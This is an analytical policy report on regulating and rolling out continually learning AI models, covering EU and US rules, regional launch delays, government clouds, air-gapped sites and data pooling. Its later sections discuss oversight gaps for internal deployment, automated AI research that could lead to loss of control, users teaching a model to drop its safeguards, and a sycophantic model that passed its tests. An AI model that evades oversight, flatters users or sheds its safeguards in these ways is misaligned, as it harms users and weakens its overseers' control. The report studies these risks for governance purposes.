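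CERRE tests the definition on software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. If the retailer retrains the software every year on recent applications, its accuracy for different demographic groups may shift. If the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, the software's predictions may change much more. Either change could be routine or substantial, depending on whether the first assessment covered it. An assessment that never mentioned learning on the job would probably not cover a new model that learns this way.

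Even planned changes to one system can cause problems in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they get worse afterward. The alarm system reacts sooner for patients whom the first system rates as high-risk. When the first system's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, its ratings change meaning, and the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system hasn't changed. If both systems learned every week, the hospital would have to keep testing them together.

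Article 15 separately covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. Suppose the recruiting software ranks graduates of one college too low. The shop never hires them, so the software gets no data showing them doing well, and further training reinforces its mistake. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. They could have the shop interview some applicants regardless of ranking, which would take staff time but give the software better evidence.

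General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under different rules. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need approval to release them. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treated a provider's later training of its own model as part of the same model's life cycle, so daily updates wouldn't turn it into a new model each day.

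Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only its modification. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Firm A trains its own copy on 100 million tokens of bookkeeping a year. At the same amount of computation per token, the firm would need 50,000 years to reach the threshold. Almost no customer will therefore become a model provider by training an agent on its own business.

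A customer can much more easily become the provider of a high-risk system. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose assistant becomes the provider by giving the assistant a high-risk purpose. CERRE finds it less clear whether this also applies when personnel staff merely ask the assistant to summarize or compare CVs. General-purpose systems also have no first assessment that defines their intended purpose, so there is no baseline for judging later changes. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), and its AI Office was still developing them in June 2026.

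### What American banks have to check

Bank supervisors put more of the responsibility for checking a model on the customer, which in this case is the bank. On April 17, 2026, three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on "model risk". The new guidance covers how banks test and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. If a vendor retrained its credit-scoring model, a bank following the guidance would check that the new version still worked on the bank's own borrowers.

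However, the guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It still applies to other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model that predicts late payments but not a language-model agent that can move money. Even for the models it covers, it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

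Bank supervisors still ask about AI agents. A source told Reuters in June that AI came up in every bank examination (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, examiners were asking how banks limited their agents, tracked the agents' decisions and could shut them down (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)).

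On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The framework creates no new requirements, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* stresses. Among other things, examiners using it look at whether a bank tests its controls, can reverse an agent's harmful actions and keeps enough records to reconstruct important actions. Reconstruction would be harder with a learning agent. If the agent wrongly blocked a customer's payment in May and its weights had changed every day since, the bank could rerun the decision only if somebody had saved the weights from that day.

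Banks therefore have good reasons to test a learning upgrade for months, but US model-risk guidance doesn't require them to. A bank that saw its rivals gain from the upgrade could move faster.

### Patel's case for periodic inspections

In his August 2026 predictions, Patel objected to proposed safety rules that rely on testing, before release, whether a general-purpose model could help with cyberattacks or with improving itself. Such rules depend on a company finishing a model's training before deploying it. If the base model changes every day with the work it does, regulators can learn little from a test in March about the model people are using in June. If the government evaluates models at all, Patel would rather it inspected providers every month or quarter. He also thinks it unwise to settle on a system of regulation now, when nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year.

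The history of the FDA's plans somewhat supports his worry about fixing rules too early. The FDA took more than five and a half years to go from its first proposal to final guidance, and few makers have used it. A law written around frozen models could likewise remain in force long after providers stop freezing them.

A provider can still test a model that changes every day by running automatic tests before each change reaches users. Cursor already does this within its five-hour cycle, and the FDA's plans depend on the same principle. Inspections alone would often come too late. If harmful updates were equally likely on any day, a quarterly inspection would find one after 45 days on average, and a monthly inspection after about 15. If the update had made the model willing to help people break into computer networks, much of the damage would be done by then.

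The first release of a learning upgrade also deserves its own thorough test, because the upgrade changes what users can do to the model. Testers could spend several weeks trying to teach a copy to ignore its safeguards. The results would still be useful after the weights changed, because they would cover how the model learns as well as what it had learned by the time of the test.

Automatic tests also find only what somebody thought to look for. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, passed the company's tests in 2025. Outside experts can't repeat weeks of work every day. Many small changes may each pass and still add up to a large one, so regulators would need to compare the model with a fixed baseline, as Fibresolve's plan does.

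Patel is right that one test before release isn't enough for a model that keeps learning, but he gives much more reason to add later inspections than to drop that test. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, already requires reporting both at release and at regular intervals. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Neither requirement involves approval by the state.

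The choice between tests and inspections affects how suddenly a learning upgrade could arrive. A required test before release might delay the upgrade for every customer by weeks or months. Under Patel's system, a provider could release the upgrade to everyone the day after an inspection and not be inspected again for up to three months.

### Which uses would wait for approval

| Use | Check on a learning upgrade | Likely effect |
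|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software in the US | New FDA application, unless an authorized plan covers the change | Months of delay |
| Ranking job applicants in the EU | New assessment if the change is substantial and unplanned, usually by the provider itself | Little before December 2, 2027; some delay afterward |
| AI in medical devices in the EU | Existing device rules, with the AI Act's duties added from August 2, 2028 | Months of delay |
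| Statistical credit models at large US banks | The bank's own validation, under guidance it doesn't have to follow | Some delay |
| Language-model agents at US banks | Questions from examiners | Depends on the bank's caution |
| Bookkeeping, programming, customer service and most office work | No approval | None from regulators |

Firm A's accounting agent belongs in the last row. No regulator has to approve it before it learns to book rebates. If the firm had an EU branch that let the agent decide which sole traders could buy on credit, the agent might count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The firm could leave that decision to an accountant and let the agent learn everything else.

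Hospitals also use AI in many ways that need no approval. The discharge-letter assistant from the earlier example would probably not need FDA authorization if it only drafted text for doctors to check. The FDA has been relaxing its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. But it still wants to review software that reads scans. It recently refused to exempt computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review and pointed their makers to change plans instead, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

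In medicine and hiring, approval generally applies to a product with a stated purpose, while the same general-purpose model may serve thousands of other products. A provider could turn on learning for programmers and bookkeepers in one week and leave it off for the makers of diagnostic software until they had finished their applications. Products awaiting approval could keep an upgrade below half of a provider's use on their own only if they accounted for at least half of the work its models do.

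## Late or missing upgrades in Europe, government clouds and disconnected sites

Regulators delay particular products, such as diagnostic software. Other customers get upgrades late because of where they live or where their computers are. Europeans have waited for several AI features, government agencies wait for security authorization, and some sites have no internet connection.

The table lists delays with known or approximate dates. "At most" means the upgrade had arrived by the end of the month or by the date shown, but may have come earlier. Most of the OpenAI dates come from the *ChatGPT release notes*. Europe here usually means the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), often with Switzerland and the UK.

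| Upgrade | Where it came late | Released elsewhere | Arrived | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram | Europe | September 27, 2023 | March 20, 2025 | 540 |
| ChatGPT's saved memories | Europe | April 29, 2024 | September 5, 2024, by one user's account | About 129 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 154 |
| Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent | Europe except the UK | January 23, 2025 | March 13, 2025 | 49 |
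| ChatGPT's memory of past chats | Europe | April 10, 2025 | May 8, 2025 | 28 |
| ChatGPT's file library | Europe | March 23, 2026 | By May 14, 2026 | At most 52 |
| Codex's control of Windows programs | Europe | May 29, 2026 | June 2026 | At most 32 |
| ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks | No regional delay | July 9, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 0 |
| ChatGPT's Computer History on Macs | Europe | August 13, 2026 | August 20, 2026 | 7 |
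| Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, on Pro plans | Europe | September 29, 2026 | Not by October 30, 2026 | At least 31 |
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's US Top Secret cloud | March 14, 2023 | Early May 2024 | About 415 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | US civilian agencies, under FedRAMP | August 28, 2023 | April 27, 2026 | 973 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Azure Government | May 13, 2024 | By February 2025 | At most 291 |
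| o3-mini | Azure Government | January 31, 2025 | By July 2025 | At most 181 |
| GPT-5.1 | Azure Government | November 13, 2025 | By April 2026 | At most 168 |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft's US Secret and Top Secret clouds | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 35 |

### What held up the European launches

In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence from EU users that year because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open some of their features to rivals. Apple argued that complying could force it to weaken its products' security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, replied that Apple was in effect admitting that the feature would shut out competitors.

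Apple's behavior fits its explanation fairly well. The Act's rules for large platforms covered the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, and Apple let Europeans use Apple Intelligence from the start on Macs set to American English. The iPhone version reached the EU in the same release that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation may also have contributed to the delay.

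For Meta AI, the obstacle was privacy law. The Irish regulator asked Meta in June 2024 to postpone training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta said that without local information it could offer only a second-rate assistant. But the assistant it released in Europe in March 2025 had not trained on EU users' data, and Meta began training on their posts about two months later. Meta could therefore have launched something similar much earlier, so part of the 540-day delay was a commercial choice.

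OpenAI's reasons are harder to establish. When it introduced memory of past chats in April 2025, it said the feature needed further outside reviews to comply with local rules in Europe. The list of excluded countries, which a forum member quotes in *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), suggests that privacy law was the reason. It included the UK and Switzerland, which have privacy laws similar to the EU's but are outside the Digital Markets Act. OpenAI had also left South Korea, another country with strict privacy law, out of the rollout of its first memory feature.

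No single law explains which countries had to wait for Operator. OpenAI released it in the UK on February 21, 2025, along with Australia, India, Japan and others, according to *OpenAI rolls out its AI agent, Operator, in several countries* (2025). The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so if privacy law alone had caused the delay, the UK should have waited too. Switzerland waited even though EU law doesn't apply there. OpenAI may have found it simpler to treat most of Europe as one region. Altman had warned at the launch that Europe would take a while, but Operator arrived there three weeks after the UK release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025).

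Some features seem to be missing from Europe for commercial reasons. OpenAI limits its personal finance feature to the United States, where it relies on partners to connect bank accounts and credit reports. The feature is also unavailable in Canada and Japan.

Competition law may also have brought ChatGPT back to WhatsApp in the EEA. The chatbot returned in July 2026, after the European Commission opened an antitrust case over Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots.

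### Models arrive on time, but memory and agents often don't

OpenAI rolled out GPT-5 worldwide in August 2025 and began rolling out GPT-6 globally in ChatGPT in October 2026. Most of the features it held back from Europe remember the user, read the user's other accounts or act on the user's computer.

A learning upgrade would probably do at least one of those things. The nearest existing example is Record & Replay, a Codex feature from June 2026. A user demonstrates a task once, such as downloading a recurring report, and Codex turns the demonstration into a reusable skill. OpenAI left the EU, the UK and Switzerland out of the first release. Europeans might get learning on the first day if it came as an ordinary new model with no special data terms, but they would more likely wait if it came as a feature that watches people work.

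OpenAI has often given European businesses features that it withheld from European individuals. In May and June 2025, customers on its Team plan could connect ChatGPT's research tool to Dropbox or SharePoint anywhere in the world, while people on personal plans in Europe could not. The European exclusion for dots applied to Pro plans but, according to the release notes, not to Business Premium. This fits the different legal roles providers have for business and personal accounts. Firm A's branch in Germany might therefore get a learning agent before its bookkeeper could use one at home.

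Upgrades can also arrive in Europe turned off. When OpenAI extended memory of recent chats to free users in June 2025, those who already had memory turned on got it automatically, except in Europe, where they had to switch it on. A year later, Codex's memory came to Europe turned off by default, according to Fla's *Codex expands app features in the EEA, UK, and Switzerland*. Few ChatGPT users chose the thinking models when they had to select them by hand, so an optional learning feature could reach every European account in a day and still be used for little of the work done there.

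### Whether Europe's wait is getting shorter

The five European delays that began before 2026 have a median of 129 days. The five from 2026 are all shorter than that so far, with a median of about a month. The difference may partly reflect which companies are in each group, since the two longest early delays were Apple's and Meta's and all the 2026 entries are OpenAI's.

OpenAI's European users waited about four months for the first memory feature in 2024, then 28 and 49 days for two launches in 2025. The delays have not clearly shortened since. One product in 2026 arrived without delay and another took a week, but the file library may have taken 52 days, and dots had not reached European Pro users after a month. OpenAI had already kept a delay to one week in May 2025, when it opened its GitHub connection to Europeans on personal plans.

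miicat_47 (2024), in *When memory will be aviable in Europe?*, is the only evidence in the table for the arrival of saved memories, and one user's access in a gradual rollout could be weeks before or after most people's. Dropping that entry wouldn't change the general pattern.

Apple has shortened its delays too. In 2025, it also held back live translation through AirPods because of the Digital Markets Act, but the feature reached the EU after about three months, compared with five for Apple Intelligence.

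Only three of the European delays lasted longer than three months, the cutoff used here for a sudden jump, and all three began before 2025. Nadella doubts that one model can gain an advantage in every region at once, but a delay of a month or two would only slightly postpone that advantage.

### FedRAMP and the classified clouds

US federal agencies generally need authorization under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to put government data in a commercial cloud service. The service falls into a Low, Moderate or High category according to how much harm a breach could do. In the traditional procedure, which often takes a year or more, the provider documents how it meets hundreds of security requirements, an independent assessor tests whether it does, and an agency reviews the results and grants authorization. Other agencies can then reuse that work.

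FedRAMP began a faster authorization track, called 20x, in 2025. It replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence that the security controls work, and providers don't need an agency sponsor. FedRAMP also prioritized certain AI services, which could apply outside the normal dates and got extra help before and after authorization. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on its list, partly because it "guarantees data separation and protection". The fast track therefore makes it easier for agencies to receive upgrades but not to contribute data to a shared pool, since it favors products that keep each agency's data separate.

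OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and the OpenAI API had obtained Moderate authorization through 20x, 973 days after ChatGPT Enterprise went on sale. The delay for individual models was much shorter. OpenAI said the authorization covered GPT-5.5, which was less than eight weeks old, since its predecessor, GPT-5.4, was released on March 5. The first authorization took a long time, but later models can probably reuse most of the same security work.

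Agents are further behind than models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists matching the commercial version as a goal, but the government version of ChatGPT still supports only Chat mode. An agency can ask a recent model to explain an invoice, but it can't give ChatGPT Work the whole month's accounts. A learning agent would therefore have little of the agency's work to learn from.

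Old features also last longer in government. OpenAI stopped business customers from creating new custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions) on October 26, 2026, but exempted FedRAMP workspaces, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

The Defense Department adds its own scale of impact levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Level 4 covers controlled but unclassified information, Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information and national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The scale does not cover Top Secret work, which has separate rules.

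These levels can delay ordinary office software for a long time. Microsoft began selling its Copilot for Word, Excel and other office programs to large businesses in November 2023. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service is FedRAMP High* gives summer 2025 as the target for releasing it to defense customers, if the government authorized it. Even on that schedule, defense customers would have waited at least 19 months.

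The most secret clouds have recently been among the quickest to get the models themselves. Microsoft took about 14 months to install GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, which then still had to test and accredit it. GPT-5.2 took 35 days to reach both the Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026). In April 2026, the older GPT-5.1 was still at the top of Microsoft's list for Azure Government, the less restricted cloud for federal, state and local agencies. Higher secrecy evidently doesn't have to mean a longer wait. Microsoft may simply have given the intelligence agencies priority.

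Azure Government was slower than commercial Azure to offer new models and to retire old ones. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the November 2024 version of GPT-4o there that October and suggested GPT-4.1 as the replacement. An agency that followed the suggestion would have moved to a model almost 18 months old. Commercial customers with older versions of GPT-4o had moved to GPT-5.1 in March. Microsoft partly relies on this delay, because it expects government customers to prepare for a replacement model by using that model's earlier commercial release.

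The gap may be narrowing. Microsoft has since brought GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to Azure Government in the same year as their commercial release. Providers also have a strong interest in these customers. OpenAI charges federal agencies no seat fees and half price for eligible usage.

### Sovereign clouds outside the United States

A sovereign cloud keeps a country's data, and often the staff and company that control it, under that country's law. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that was planned to launch in 2026. It was to run in Germany on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology. Agencies that waited for it would get OpenAI's models at least 28 months after private firms could buy ChatGPT Enterprise.

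A cloud that must stay separate needs its own chips. OpenAI and SAP planned to use 4,000 AI processors in Germany and add more if demand justified it. A provider shipping a learning upgrade worldwide can shift spare computing capacity between ordinary data centers, but not into a separate German cloud. The operator would need enough capacity there to serve the model and, if the upgrade changes the model's weights, to train it as well.

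A customer who restricts where the model runs can face a similar delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, 2026, without support for customers who require processing in the United Arab Emirates. Someone in Dubai whose employer had no such requirement could still use the model.

### How a disconnected site gets a new model

An on-premises model runs on the customer's own machines, which may still be connected to the internet. An air-gapped model runs on a network with no connection to outside systems. Military bases, intelligence agencies and some power plants and factories use such networks because a hacker can't reach them directly.

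Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, as machines that the customer installs in its own building. The machines never have to connect to Google or the internet, and the customer or a trusted partner can run them. Google made Gemini models generally available on them in August 2025, about 20 months after developers first got access to Gemini through the ordinary API.

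The details of an update vary, but a careful operator usually follows these steps:

1. On a connected computer, the operator downloads the files and checks the supplier's digital signature, which would reveal any alteration.
2. Security staff scan the files and record a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from their contents.
3. Someone carries the files in on an approved drive, or sends them through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.
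4. Inside, staff check the fingerprint again and test the model on a separate machine.
5. They switch users to the new model but keep the old one in case something goes wrong.

Moving the model takes little time. DeepSeek-V3 is about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which takes 22 minutes to copy from a drive that reads 500 megabytes a second, or an hour and a half to send through a data diode at one gigabit a second. Most of the delay comes from testing and from how often the site accepts updates. A site that accepts them every quarter will wait 45 days on average, plus testing time.

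Firm A could do much the same with an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. It would run the model on its own server and could keep it for ten years, because no provider could retire it or redirect the firm's requests to a newer one. This is the strongest form of version pinning, but the firm also gives up the provider's help. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, it could restore the previous version for everyone in about a day. A developer of open weights can only publish a warning, which firms may not read.

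Auditing is simple while the model stays frozen. An inspector compares the fingerprint of the running weights with the approved one and reads the request log, which never leaves the site. If the model learns by changing its weights, the fingerprint changes too, and the inspector can't tell from it whether a useful lesson or an attack caused the change. The operator could save a signed copy of the learned part every week and test it before use. Storing lessons as notes would avoid this problem because the approved weights would stay the same.

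Some agencies might not allow local learning. William Chappell, who led Microsoft's work on the GPT-4 system for intelligence agencies, told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. This was meant to stop secrets from entering the model and reaching people without permission to see them. If an agency did allow learning, and its teams had access to different secrets, it would have to separate what its AI agents learn by team, much as a law firm might separate lessons by client.

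### Lessons can go in without coming out

A disconnected site can receive a learning algorithm on the same drive as a new model. Suppose a naval repair yard installs the algorithm, and its agent learns from the mechanics that a certain pump usually fails because of a worn seal. The agent then diagnoses the fault correctly, but the provider doesn't know about the seal, or even whether the agent has learned anything.

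To pool the lesson, the yard would have to send something out. Security staff can read a two-page note about pump seals and decide whether to release it. They can't review an adapter's several hundred million numbers that way, so the safe course would be to keep it as secret as the records it learned from. Disconnected sites could therefore slowly share a few written lessons, but are very unlikely to share weights with a commercial pool.

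The yard could still receive the merged lessons of thousands of commercial repair shops on the next drive. A provider could refuse to supply customers who contribute nothing in return, but governments can pay well and would be unlikely to accept that condition for classified work.

The provider may have a better reason to hesitate, because it would see no conversations at an air-gapped site. Anthropic considered stored conversations essential for detecting sophisticated misuse of its most capable models. A provider worried about what users might teach a learning model could withhold it from such sites or supply only a frozen version.

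### How much AI use is late or out of reach

There is no good figure for the share of AI work done in these places, but user counts suggest that Europe has roughly 15% of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide at 800 million that October. Comparing monthly users with weekly ones inflates Europe's share, but the EU count also omits people who never used search. Neither count measures how much work the model did.

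Government use is harder to estimate. The US government's civilian employees and active-duty troops make up roughly 2% of American workers. If they used AI as much as other workers, they would account for about 2% of American use and a smaller share of the world's. The share on government clouds could be lower, because most of them can also use ordinary commercial services for some work, or higher, because intelligence agencies may use far more AI per person than the average office.

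Nobody can count how much models are used on disconnected machines, because those machines send out no usage data. Download counts don't measure use, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a whole factory. The 29% of traffic on Vercel's gateway that goes to open models doesn't measure disconnected use either, because those models mostly run on hosting companies' connected servers.

In the earlier traffic example, pinned customers moved evenly over a year and the new version had 54.8% of use on day 90. If Europe accounts for 15% of use and gets the version 49 days late, as it did with Operator, that share falls only to 53.6%. If Europe doesn't get the version by day 90, the share falls to 46.6%, and the upgrade is no longer fleet-wide within three months.

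Government clouds and disconnected sites could have a similar effect if they are large enough. If Europe gets the upgrade 49 days late, they would have to make up about 6.5% of the provider's use, and receive no upgrade in the first 90 days, to bring the new version down to half. Their share may well be smaller than that for a company that sells mainly through its own cloud, but it could be much larger for a company that publishes its weights.

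## How much of a jump remains if business customers are left out

Europe makes up a modest part of a provider's use, but business customers may account for half of it or more. Even if nearly all of them kept their data to themselves, a sudden jump in pooled learning could still happen, because a jump doesn't have to draw on the whole fleet to matter. The provider can also learn from consumers who allow training and from its own staff and agents, and Firm A's contract affects neither.

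The consumer side is very large. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users earlier in 2026, and The Information put the number near 1 billion in late July. OpenAI's figure is self-reported, and neither figure measures how much work those users do with ChatGPT.

### A pool of 35%

As an invented example, suppose business customers account for half of a provider's use and let it pool 2% of their sessions. Consumers account for 40% of use and leave training switched on for 60% of their sessions. The provider's own use is the remaining 10%, and it can pool all of that without asking anyone.

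| Type of use | Share of all use | Part that enters the pool | Contribution to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 50% | 2% | 1% of all use |
| Consumer | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Internal | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 35% |

The provider can therefore learn from about a third of all use even though businesses have almost entirely refused. Consumers' choices affect that share far more than businesses' choices do. If business consent doubled to 4%, the pool would grow by one percentage point, but if half of the consenting consumers opted out, it would shrink by 12.

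The result also depends on the company. OpenAI has said that enterprise customers brought in more than 40% of its revenue, so an even split is a reasonable guess for it. Amodei said in 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. If use were 80% business, 10% consumer and 10% internal, with the same consent rates, the pool would be only 17.6%.

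The provider could still release the model trained on this pool to everyone, including firms that contributed nothing. In the first example, if no business customer adopted the model within three months, it would account for exactly half of the provider's use. Adoption by a single business customer could then be enough to meet the threshold for a fleet-wide upgrade.

### What the missing half contains

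On the flatter of the two error curves used earlier, if an agent would mishandle 5% of tasks after learning from everyone's data, it would mishandle about 5.6% after learning from 35% of it. This assumes that all sessions are equally useful, but an agent won't learn how to book a supplier rebate from a million conversations about holidays and homework.

If the AI can learn that kind of work only from business sessions, the relevant share is 2%, and the error rate rises to 7.4% on the flatter curve or 16% on the steeper one. The effect is larger for rare cases. Suppose the provider's business customers run 10 million sessions a year and one in a million involves a particular customs dispute. The provider would have a 97% chance of seeing the dispute at least once if 35% of those sessions entered the pool, but only an 18% chance if 2% did.

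Businesses also use AI differently. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (September 2025) reported that 77% of companies' use through Anthropic's API involved automation, and companies often handed over the whole task. A later edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, found that just over half of the conversations in Anthropic's own chat app were collaborative, meaning the user was learning, revising something or getting feedback. A pool of data made up mostly of chats would therefore contain many explanations and drafts but few records of an agent running a process from start to finish.

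Leaving out business customers still leaves some work data, because people also use personal accounts for work. The same Anthropic report found over 3,000 distinct work tasks in the chat app. But a bookkeeper who asks how to treat an odd invoice rarely comes back to report what the auditor later thought of it, so the provider gets the question without the outcome that an agent would need to learn from.

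### The provider's own agents

A provider's internal use requires no customer consent and no separation between tenants. Staff can move to a new version the day it is ready. Privacy law still protects the employees, but their agents mostly handle the company's own code and experiments.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remainder includes code that other software generated. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform. These self-reported figures show how much experience a learning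 model could collect before any customer used it, but they don't show that the agents keep what they learn, and Anthropic has not claimed that they do.

Outsiders have few ways to check such figures. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The best outside check so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.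 It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's reply that publishing what drives the speedup could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. The redactions don't obviously make the company's earlier claims look better, since METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

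Regulation often starts only when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which could be enforced only against systems released outside the company. Regulators could demand code, data and weights, but they would have to know which company to investigate, and they would have no sign of a purely internal system. The paper adds that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal research agent may be able to run code on company servers, which a public chatbot can't do. California's SB 53 narrows the gap in regulation, but only by requiring reports.

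Patel expects competition to make companies release learning models quickly, because deployment is where the models learn. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests nearly the opposite, that companies may increasingly hold back their best systems to gain an advantage over competitors. Both could be right about different skills. A company that wants its model to learn litigation has to release it to lawyers, but a company that wants its model to learn AI research already employs researchers the model can learn from.

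### Whether learning AI research is enough

This internal route matters most to people worried about losing control of AI. A model that learns AI research, unlike one that learns bookkeeping from 10,000 wholesalers, can help build a successor that is even better at research. The company can repeat this cycle without using any customer sessions. Experiments also give quicker feedback than audits. In one Anthropic test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that such multiples don't carry over to real training runs.

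Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz is far more alarmed, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

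However, skill at AI research may not carry over to other work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's doubling applies to "well-specified" tasks, which software can grade, and that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues more generally that performance on one benchmark reveals little about performance on another. Agents have also spread very unevenly. Software engineering made up nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, although that may reflect slow adoption elsewhere as much as a lack of skill.

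Even within research, Claude's judgment has clear limits. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. A second copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Writing more code doesn't remove this limit. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, points out that the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic doesn't mean eight times as much research. He still infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, if code quality hasn't fallen, but some of his colleagues disagree.

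The objection about transfer is strong for particular lessons but weaker for methods of learning. 30,000 research agents studying training runs won't learn that Firm A's largest supplier pays back 4%. But if they found an algorithm that needed ten corrections where today's would need a thousand, Firm A's agent could use it to learn rebates from the firm's own accountants in a week, inside its own tenant, and the provider would never see the ledger. Anthropic expects that systems capable of automating AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science, though it has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells such systems.

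The most serious risks also don't depend on whether a model's skills transfer to bookkeeping. Breaking into computers and designing new models both draw on programming, which internal agents practice all day. A model could become dangerous in those ways and still handle freight invoices badly. So leaving out business data would limit a jump's economic effect considerably, but its danger much less.

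### Whether separate learners are safer

If customers refuse to share their data and each firm ends up with its own learning agent, a bad lesson learned at one firm stays there. Suppose 10,000 firms use learning agents, and any learner has a 1% chance each month of picking up a harmful habit. With one shared model, all 10,000 firms are affected at once in about one month out of a hundred. With separate learners, about 100 firms are affected every month.

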